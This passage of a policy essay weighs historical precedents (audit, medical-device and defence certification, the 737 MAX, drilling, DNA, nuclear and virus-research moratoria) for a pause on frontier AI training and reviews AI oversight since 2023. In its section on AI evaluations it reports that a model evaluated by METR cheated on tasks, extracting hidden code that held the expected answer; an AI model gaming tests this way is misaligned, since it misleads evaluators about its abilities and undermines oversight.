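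The board's funding also helps keep it independent, because the money comes from a levy on public companies rather than from audit firms or taxpayers. Frontier AI has so few developers that a levy on them alone would leave inspectors dependent on the companies they inspect. A government might do better to tax sales of AI chips.

### Too few assessors for medical devices

In March 2010 French officials found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that the company paid, had approved its quality system without testing the implants.

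The European Union adopted stricter rules for medical devices in April 2017. Private assessors, called notified bodies, still certify the riskier devices and charge the manufacturers, but they have to make surprise visits, and all of them had to reapply for permission to work. The first received permission in January 2019. The rules were due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed them by a year because of Covid. Manufacturers of devices with old certificates had until May 2024 at the latest to get new ones.

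There weren't enough notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, to do this in time. ANMDMR (2023), the Romanian medicines and devices agency, described an imminent risk of shortages and a possible public health crisis. The EU therefore moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for pacemakers and other higher-risk devices (British government, *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period*) and to the end of 2028 for most others (DQS, a certifier). Even after the change, Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* put the expected number of notified bodies for the whole EU at only 43.

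Postponing the deadline was much quicker than training assessors. It took 73 days, from the proposal on 6 January 2023 to publication of the final law on 20 March (European Sources Online, 2023). The extension also revived some expired certificates.

A government that let AI training resume only after certification could come under similar pressure if it had too few assessors. The pressure would probably be weaker, because patients can't do without pacemakers, whereas AI customers could keep using existing models during a pause. But the companies would lose money every week, and they would have a good argument for resuming training if they were waiting only because of a shortage of assessors.

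### Seven years of cybersecurity certification

The US defence department requires contractors to protect sensitive information. It had a written security standard before it had a certification programme, but contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to have outside assessors check it.

The department unveiled the programme in 2019, according to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026), and has paused it several times. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the first version came out in 2020, the Biden administration began a review in early 2021, and that November it cut the certification levels from five to three and let many contractors keep assessing themselves. The rulemaking then took about three more years; the law firm Greenberg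 Traurig (2026) dates the final programme rule to October 2024.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and consisted mainly of self-assessments, according to the Department of War's *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025). Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later. On 13 July 2026, four months before that date, the department suspended them and ordered a 60-day review, which it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). In September it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts too. Its task force has since outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

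Cost was one reason for the suspension. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* cites official estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If these figures are right, most of the expense came from meeting and documenting the standard, and removing the assessors saved only about a third of the total. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told Congress he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for everything. He wanted to keep the standard as strict but apply it to less information.

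The programme was also short of assessors. *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*, a post on the GovEvents trade blog, counted fewer than 100 assessment firms for as many as 70,000 contractors. With 70,000 contractors, each firm would have more than 700 to assess on average. If each firm finished one assessment a week, the first round would take about 14 years, but certificates last only three years.

The self-assessments still have some value, because a contractor that lies about its security can face a claim for fraud. An AI regulator could similarly require, early in a pause, a senior executive at each company to sign a statement about matters such as who has access to the company's models, with penalties for a false one. This would need a law but no assessors, and inspectors could check the statements later.

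### One aircraft, twenty months

Boeing's 737 MAX is a useful comparison because the regulator, its rules and its test pilots already existed. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in March 2019, three days after the second crash. It allowed flights again 20 months later, on 18 November 2020. During that time Boeing rewrote the software, FAA pilots found another fault while testing the aircraft in a simulator, and regulators from several countries reviewed how airlines should train their pilots. Covid slowed some of this work. Other regulators wanted their own checks, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft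 until January 2023.

Repairing the aircraft took much of the 20 months, so not all of that time counts as certification. But this was a single product, and the company was losing billions of dollars, so it had a strong reason to hurry. A new AI regulator that found a serious fault in a model should not expect to clear the corrected version in a few weeks.

The original certification had failed partly because it lacked independence. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf, and an international review in 2019 found that the agency's staff had known too little about the software to judge it. Governments may be tempted to let AI developers certify their own systems in the same way, since so many of the experts work for them.

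The table gives the four cases in months, except where it says otherwise.

| Case | Trigger | Trigger to mandate | Mandate to opening | Mandate to first binding decision | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit firms | Enron scandal, October 2001 | 9 | 5 | 15 (registrations) | Behind schedule in 2004 |
| EU medical devices | Implant scandal, March 2010 | 85 | 21 (first assessor authorised) | No clear date | Due by the end of 2028 |
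| US defence contractors | Announcement, 2019 | About 5 years (final rule) | 0 (existing department) | 13 (mostly self-assessment) | Outside assessments suspended |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Ethiopian crash, March 2019 | 0 (existing powers) | 0 (existing agency) | 3 days after the crash (grounding) | 20 months for one aircraft type |

### AI models that outgrow their tests

In all four cases, assessors had at least a rough idea of what to look for. AI assessors would often lack a test that works. One of the best-known measures of what models can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert would need. It gives a model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple way to write the curve is

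*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Suppose a model completes 90% of the eight-hour tasks, and the test has hardly any longer ones. If *b* is 1, the model's time horizon is 72 hours, and if *b* is 2, it is 24 hours. To tell which figure is closer, the testers need long tasks that the model sometimes fails.

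METR ran short of long tasks for testing AI models in 2026. In January, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take an expert eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). By September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

METR now has a newer suite of tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The 16-hour warning was about the older suite, so it no longer fairly describes METR's best tests. But according to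 the update's full title, the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One of the new tasks asks models to design AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Open-ended tasks like this are closer to real research, but they would be awkward for a certifier to use, because two experts may score the same answer differently and a company that failed would dispute the result.

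The time between METR's updates supports the "moving target" argument for a pause. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, they would have grown almost sixfold in the ten months between the January and November suites, and a six-month pause on all training would delay a nearly threefold increase.

Longer tasks don't solve every problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. A certifier could count cheating as failure, but then a model that cheats on most tasks would appear less capable than it is.

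Tests may also make models look more capable than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work, and that company data show AI managing far shorter research tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. A regulator that refused every model with a time horizon above some limit could therefore refuse models that pose little danger.

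A time horizon measures a model's ability, but a safety certificate has to cover what the model will do with that ability. A test can show that a model can carry out a cyberattack. It is much harder to show that it can't, because another tester might get it to succeed with different instructions, and harder still to show that it never would.

### Certifying the company instead of the model

A certifier without valid tests can still examine how a company works, including whether it stores its models securely, keeps records of training runs, reports incidents and runs the tests it has promised. This is usually called process certification, and it already exists for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, came out in December 2023, and Anthropic had a certificate under it by January 2025.

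Process certification can be useful. A company that controls access to its models is less likely to have them stolen, and one that keeps records is easier to investigate after an accident. Assessors can check both practices without knowing how to align AI. But a certificate shows only that the company followed certain procedures when the assessors visited. Two companies could follow the same procedures, and one could still build a much more dangerous model than the other.

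The breast implant company is the clearest warning, because it had a certified quality system while using the wrong silicone. Kirsten Davies, the defence department's chief information officer, made a similar complaint about CMMC, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security". By then the department had gone back to relying mostly on self-assessment, which has the same weakness and less outside scrutiny.

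PCAOB inspectors examine a firm's procedures, including how it pays and promotes its partners, but they also check the work on selected audits. This is better than examining procedures alone, because checking the work is how they found accounts that needed correcting. AI inspectors could similarly repeat a few of a company's safety tests. They would catch false or careless results, but not a test that measures the wrong thing.

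Auditors would need much better access than outside testers usually get. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment. METR worked without pay, which helps its independence, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

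METR also spent several months on a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The public version of the study leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, so readers can't check them.

Some secrecy is compatible with proper inspection. The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. But the law sets this rule, and the firms can't change it. A legal mandate for AI inspectors could also set disclosure rules that AI companies can't change, and would probably improve audits more than a larger budget would.

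### What money can speed up

Money would solve the shortage of assessors much more easily for AI than for medical devices or defence contractors. Suppose five companies each produce six new models or major updates a year, and a team needs three months to assess one. Eight teams could handle all 30. The specialists would be expensive, but a government could afford them, and nobody would have to train thousands of assessors first.

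Money can also pay for longer tests. Timing an expert on a month-long task takes a month, but a hundred experts could work on a hundred tasks at once. Lawyers could draft rules on access and independence in the meantime. A regulator could adopt existing security and record-keeping standards on an interim basis, as the PCAOB did with auditing standards.

Closing the evaluation gap between test results and real behaviour will require more research. More researchers could try more ideas at once, but some of the evidence will come only from observing models in use for months.

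If a government made certification a condition for resuming training, the length of the pause would depend mostly on what companies had to show. They could probably meet a basic standard for security and records within a year if assessors were available. If they had to show that a model was safe, the pause could last for years, and the government would be under constant pressure to accept a weaker test.

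## What earlier moratoria produced while they lasted

In 2010 the United States government suspended deepwater oil drilling for six months to write new safety rules. This is the closest precedent for a short pause on AI training, because officials chose the end date in advance and meant to regulate before it arrived. Governments and scientists have also paused genetic engineering experiments, nuclear licensing, research on dangerous viruses and approvals of genetically modified crops. Apart from a local pause in Cambridge, Massachusetts, none of these began with a fixed end date, so they are better evidence about pauses that last until a condition is met.

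### Six months without deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The well leaked oil until July. On 28 May the Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months, which halted 33 operations (Daly, 2010, *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf*).

On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order. He thought the department had not explained why an explosion on one rig made all the others dangerous. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the same day that he would issue a new order, so companies did not rush back to work. On 12 July he suspended drilling again until 30 November, defining the ban by the equipment a rig used instead of the depth of the water.

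The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* sets out what officials wanted from the pause. Operators would show that they could respond to a large spill. Officials would find out how to make blowout containment equipment more readily available, and investigators would gather evidence about what caused the explosion. The department would issue interim safety rules.

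The department did issue the rules. An interim rule on drilling safety, published on 14 October, required engineers to certify the design of each well. It also required independent experts to confirm that the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that seals a well in an emergency, could cut through the drill pipe. The rule came out less than five months after the moratorium began, whereas the ordinary rules in GAO's sample took about four years on average. A second rule, published the next day, required every operator to have a written system for managing safety. The department had proposed that rule in June 2009, ten months before the explosion.

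JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010) reports that Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, about seven weeks early, after reading a report by the head of the drilling regulator. In a Department of the Interior decision memo, he found "sufficient progress" on each suspected root cause of the accident. Zeitvogel's *US lifts Gulf of Mexico deepwater drilling ban* (2010) quotes him as saying that drilling could resume for companies able to "clear the higher bar that we have set". Each company's chief executive would have to certify that the company had followed the rules, and the department said inspectors intended to visit every deepwater operation before it restarted.

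Safety may not have been the only reason the deepwater drilling moratorium ended early. *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010), an Associated Press report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, notes that a judge was considering another challenge to the moratorium and that elections were less than a month away. Voters were blaming Democrats for the ban, among other things. Government economists estimated that it had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast.

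Peter Lehner, who ran the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called lifting the deepwater drilling moratorium premature because nobody yet knew exactly why the well had blown out (*Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, NRDC, 2010). Madia thought officials did not appear confident that they had done enough (*Interior Lifts Drilling Ban, Crosses Fingers*, 2010). The president's commission on the spill reported in January 2011, and engineers finished examining the blowout preventer that March, so even the full six months would have been too short for either investigation. Salazar accepted in his memo that the investigations would lead to further safety measures.

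Companies couldn't start drilling again right after the moratorium ended. In *Deepwater moratorium is dead* (Killalea, 2010), an industry magazine's editor blamed a backlog of permits on the new rules and an apparent shortage of inspectors. He also reported that a judge had rejected the interim drilling rule, though the department said it still applied. The ruling seems to have concerned an earlier notice to operators, whose requirements had largely been moved into the rule. Companies also had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed, and the equipment wasn't ready until February 2011. The department approved the first permit for a new deepwater well on 28 February. Officials had planned a six-month moratorium and ended it after four and a half months, but in practice it stopped most deepwater drilling for nine months.

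The lasting institutions for regulating offshore drilling came after the 2010 moratorium had ended. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, a single agency leased the seabed, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered its break-up within a month of the explosion, but the separate safety bureau did not open until October 2011, almost a year after the moratorium ended. The main rule on well control did not come out until April 2016. Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. The House of Representatives approved a bill in July 2010, during the moratorium, but the Senate never voted on it.

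A pause of a few months was long enough for an existing agency to issue emergency rules under powers it already had, but too short to find the cause of the accident, open a new agency or pass a law. This is probably the most useful result in this history for anyone planning a short pause on AI, though no AI regulator has powers like those the Interior Department had over drilling.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

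In the summer of 1973, biologists at a conference realised they could now join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, according to a chronology from the National Library of Medicine. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who led the response, published a letter with ten colleagues in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that used animal tumour viruses or that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, as Time's *Doomsday* explains.

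The scientists who called for the recombinant DNA moratorium had no power to enforce it, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It ended seven months later, in February 1975, at the Asilomar conference in California. The scientists there had little data about the risks. They agreed, over some loud objections, that most of the work could resume under strict precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, and that some experiments should wait.

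The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after the moratorium ended. Scientists followed the Asilomar precautions in the meantime. The pause itself produced temporary rules that people were willing to obey, and the official rules took more than twice as long to arrive.

Those rules also had a large gap, because NIH made them a condition of its grants and a company that took no NIH money could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s to cover everyone, but none became law. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), the guidelines still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, and a proposed replacement would work the same way. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) presents the replacement as a modernisation of a framework that is nearly 50 years old.

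One city, Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap. In July 1976, two weeks after the guidelines came out, its council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the request. A board of local residents questioned scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. In February 1977 the council made these rules law for every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

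Cambridge is the clearest example of a short pause doing what its supporters hoped. Within seven months, the city had a binding law that covered everyone. But the council could both ask for the pause and pass the law, and NIH had already written the technical standards. A government that paused AI training today would have to write most of the standards itself.

### Finished reactors without licences

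On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing licences for new reactors while it worked out what had gone wrong, and set no end date for the pause. Most reactors already running kept operating.

The NRC paused licensing of new reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. A presidential commission reported that October. In February 1980, after eleven months, the NRC let a new reactor in Tennessee start up at low power. By then its staff had drawn up a first set of repairs and ordered most of them at existing plants too. The NRC's full action plan followed in May 1980. In August it issued its rule on emergency planning and the first licence since the accident to run a new reactor at full power.

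The most unusual result was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the electricity companies founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect their own plants. It recruited many of its staff from the navy's nuclear programme and kept its reports confidential. It had no legal powers, but companies had to be members to get insurance from the industry's own insurer, and INPO told chief executives how their plants compared with others.

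INPO is an encouraging precedent for AI companies building their own auditing body during a pause, but the electricity companies had stronger reasons to cooperate. They knew that another accident at any plant could close all of them. They also had local monopolies, so a company lost nothing by showing one in the next state a better way to run a reactor. AI companies share the first motive to some extent, but they compete for the same customers and have good reasons to hide their methods.

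### Two pauses on virus research

Gain-of-function research changes pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful or easier to spread. Scientists use it to predict how diseases might evolve and to prepare vaccines. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten continue.

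The government again set no end date. It paid for a study of the risks and benefits, an advisory board reported in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began. Only a handful of projects went through the review in the following years.

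In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy, this time without a pause. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 May President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, to revise or replace it. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy and called for suspending federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until they finished.

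The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order and 321 days late.

Even then the suspension continued. The policy permanently bars federal money for research that meets its definition of dangerous, and requires independent review of research that might meet it. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued their own guidance and the new review body exists. Agencies had 90 days to set up the body. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one part and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter one, which made NIH's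 guidance due on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes included no such guidance and still described the research as paused. The list included other NIH notices from mid-November, so it was probably up to date.

A suspension that could have ended after four months has therefore lasted more than eighteen. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. As with recombinant DNA, the rules mostly don't cover privately funded work. The 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days to address this. The 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new statute.

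### Europe's unwritten moratorium

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing them. Together they had enough votes to do it. Although no law imposed the moratorium, it lasted almost five years.

The European Union passed several laws in that time. A directive in 2001 tightened the assessment of new crops. A law of January 2002 created the European Food Safety Authority to give independent scientific advice. Two regulations of September 2003 set up a new approval procedure and required labels on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient was genetically modified. They applied from April 2004, and in May the European Commission approved a type of sweetcorn for import after national governments failed to agree.

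The stop accounts for only some of this. Mad cow disease and a scandal over dioxin in Belgian chicken feed did more than the stop to bring about the food authority. But the blocking governments had named the labelling law as their condition for letting approvals resume. The Commission and the seed companies wanted those approvals, so they had a reason to help the law pass. This supports the idea that companies will press a legislature to act if they can't restart until it does.

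Meeting the condition did not end the opposition, though. Several governments kept voting against new crops, and the next approval for planting, of a potato, did not come until 2010. Since 2015 individual countries have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006, two years after the moratorium ended, the WTO ruled that it had caused undue delay, but did not decide whether the crops were safe.

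### The moratoria side by side

| Case | Planned length | Actual length | Built before it ended | Came only later | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until a conference had met | 7 months | Provisional precautions | NIH guidelines (1976) | Agreement at Asilomar |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | 6 months | 4.5 months, or 9 to the first new permit | Two safety rules | Safety bureau (2011), well control rule (2016) | Salazar's decision, under legal and political pressure |
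| Nuclear licensing, 1979 | Not set | 11 months | INPO, first repairs | Full action plan, emergency planning rule | First low-power licence |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Not set | 38 months | Review framework | First reviews | Adoption of the framework |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | At least until a policy due in 4 months | Over 18 months so far | Funding policy | Agency guidance | Still in force in late November 2026 |
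| European modified crops, 1999 | Until new rules existed | 59 months | Food authority, labelling law | Trade ruling (2006), national bans (2015) | Commission approval of a sweetcorn |

The drilling moratorium was the only one in the table with a fixed end date and the only one to end early. Moratoria that were to last until officials finished a piece of work could go on for years.

### Was it the stop or the disaster?

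New rules followed each of these stops, but some would probably have come anyway. The stops after Deepwater Horizon and Three Mile Island began within weeks of the accidents, so it is hard to tell whether the accident or the stop led officials to act.

The details suggest that the new rules were mostly a response to the disasters, not a product of the pauses. The Interior Department's two rules also applied to shallow-water drilling, which it had never suspended. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered repairs at reactors that were still running. Since regulators could write rules for activities that continued, they probably didn't need a pause to write them. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* likewise credits the accident with the stricter standards of 1979 to 1985. The nuclear evidence calls for some caution, because the NRC describes its own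 short history's findings on events after 1979 as "preliminary and tentative".

The moratorium made more difference to compliance. Deepwater drilling companies had to meet the new rules before they could drill again, whereas a company that is already operating can ask for more time, and often gets it. An AI pause would have this advantage even if it didn't speed up the rules.

Virus research gives a rough comparison without a fresh disaster each time. The government has now written rules for it three times:

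- With funding paused, it took 38 months, from October 2014 to December 2017.
- Without a pause, it took about 27 months, from a request for advice in February 2022 to the policy of May 2024.
- With funding suspended, it took over 14 months, from May 2025 to July 2026, and the guidance was still missing four months later.

These three cases give no sign that stopping the research reliably made the rules come sooner. But three cases can't show much, particularly because the rules differed in scope and the last group of officials could start from the previous policy.

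Trump's 2025 order also allows a small comparison between writing rules during a pause and writing them without one. It required officials to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but people could still buy the DNA, and the old requirements stayed in force in the meantime. That work also ran late, but NIH published its guidance on 13 November 2026, when the guidance for the suspended research had still not appeared. The screening rules may simply have been easier to write.

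Cambridge and Europe are the best evidence that a moratorium can help produce regulation. In both places, a moratorium preceded a law that might otherwise have taken much longer or never passed. The people who imposed it had enough votes to prevent a restart until they got the rules they wanted. The Cambridge council could pass the law itself, while the five European governments could only refuse to approve crops until others joined them, which took years.

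### Where the pressure went

A pause may reassure people enough that they stop asking for regulation, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the drilling case, people kept arguing, but increasingly about the moratorium itself. The debate moved from how to make drilling safe in May to jobs by October, when candidates were arguing about them and the easiest way to relieve the political pressure was to lift the ban. Oil companies, rig workers and Gulf politicians all lost money or votes each week it continued, while most people who feared another spill had no comparable stake in the details of blowout preventers.

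About two years after Three Mile Island, when the halt on nuclear licensing had already ended, Congress held a hearing on reactors that companies expected to finish before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would let them run. The hearing's chair called the delays "a matter of great concern to me", according to a transcript held by the NRC. The reforms of those years included stricter safety standards and attempts to speed up licensing.

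By contrast, the public took much more interest in recombinant DNA after the moratorium than during it, as the Cambridge hearings and the bills in Congress show. By asking for a stop, the scientists had told everyone that their work might be dangerous. The interest had faded by about 1980, as experiments went on without accidents and NIH relaxed its guidelines. AI campaigners might therefore have a few years after a pause to get a law passed, unless something persuades people sooner that the alarm was false.

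In the gain-of-function case, the pressure to finish the policy on time seems to have been too weak. People who feared the research already had the suspension, so they had less reason to insist on the policy. The scientists who wanted to resume had little influence with the White House. The missed deadline didn't hurt anyone with power over the officials writing the policy.

Whether pressure lasts seems to depend on who loses from the stop and how much influence they have. Powerful losers will push for an early end and may accept rules in exchange, while a stop that hurts only people with little influence can continue without rules. AI companies' influence is much closer to that of oil companies than that of virologists. A government that paused training for six months should expect demands by about the fourth month to end the pause early, and should have its interim rules ready by then.

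### How far the cases resemble AI

| Case | Who had to stop | Money at stake | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small community of research scientists | Little in 1974 | Difficult, but researchers had to publish to get credit |
| Deepwater drilling | Operators of 33 projects | Up to about $3 billion in rig hire over six months | Rigs are easy to see |
| Nuclear licensing | Companies with unfinished reactors | Billions of dollars in plants | A reactor can't start up unnoticed |
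| Gain-of-function, both pauses | Dozens of federally funded projects at most in 2014 | Mainly research grants | Funders know what they pay for, but private work is harder to see |
| European modified crops | A few seed companies | About $300 million a year in American maize exports, by US estimates | Laboratory tests can find modified DNA |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | Far more than in any other case | Large training runs are easier to detect than post-training |

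The drilling figure assumes that each of the 33 rigs cost $500,000 a day to hire, roughly what BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon. Over 180 days, that comes to just under $3 billion, though many of the rigs were cheaper.

AI has few actors, which makes a pause easier to arrange than the one on recombinant DNA, but the money at stake makes it harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals, like those at Asilomar, may hold back but commercial rivals rarely do. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for customers before share sales that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

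The contrast is fair, though the scientists did have some commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. If Berg had written his letter a few years later, when investors were already paying for the research, agreement might have been much harder to get.

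It is also easier to check that companies have stopped drilling than that they have stopped training AI. An inspector can fly over a rig, and an oil company can't drill part of a well in secret. An AI company could hide a prohibited training run by calling it post-training or splitting it between several data centres. In the 2014 funding pause, the government avoided most of this problem by stopping only work it paid for. It couldn't do the same for AI, because private investors pay for the largest models.

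The oil industry already had engineering standards for wells and blowout preventers in 2010, and the Interior Department could make many of them compulsory by citing them in its rules. Drilling science also changed very little in six months. AI regulators have few such standards to borrow, and training methods would keep improving unless the pause also covered research.

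## How fast oversight of AI has been built since 2023

AI companies kept training models after the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, so the years since show how quickly governments build AI oversight without one. Governments set up some parts of it within weeks, but other parts still didn't exist in December 2026.

### The first six months

The earliest order came from Italy's data protection authority, which had little to do with AI safety. On 31 March 2023, nine days after the date on the letter, it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service four weeks later. The authority could act quickly because privacy law already applied to chatbots, but that law gave it no power to regulate whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon.

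China went further, requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and final rules in July, which took effect on 15 August. On 31 August, Baidu and several other companies released chatbots with official approval, so the regulator had gone from a draft to its first decisions in under five months. It already had broad powers over online services and years of practice in finding politically unwelcome content, the main thing it was checking for. The detailed standard for the assessments came out only in February 2024. The rules exempted models that companies kept for research, so they would not have stopped a training run.

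Gary Marcus complained in September 2023 that no new laws had passed. That was true of the United States and Europe, but China's rules were already binding.

Seven companies promised the White House on 21 July 2023 to let outsiders test their models before release. The Future of Life Institute also counted emergency White House meetings and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law among the developments since its letter. In October, seven months after the letter and a month after a six-month pause would have ended, President Biden issued a binding order requiring companies to report very large training runs, relying on a defence production law from 1950. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024, but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which took only his signature.

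### Europe's AI Act

The EU signed its AI Act into law in June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission had proposed the Act 38 months earlier, in April 2021, but that version dealt with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. Counting from the 2021 proposal therefore overstates how long Europe took to respond to frontier AI.

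The EU's AI Office opened in February 2024, four months before it had a law to enforce. Duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

In September 2024 independent experts started writing a code of practice to show companies how to comply with the EU's AI Act. The law set a deadline of May 2025, but they finished on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. The work took a little over nine months. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

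Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It used its investigative powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

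These requests don't oblige a company to change or withdraw a model, so they are not binding decisions in the sense of the five dates. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had done none of these things.

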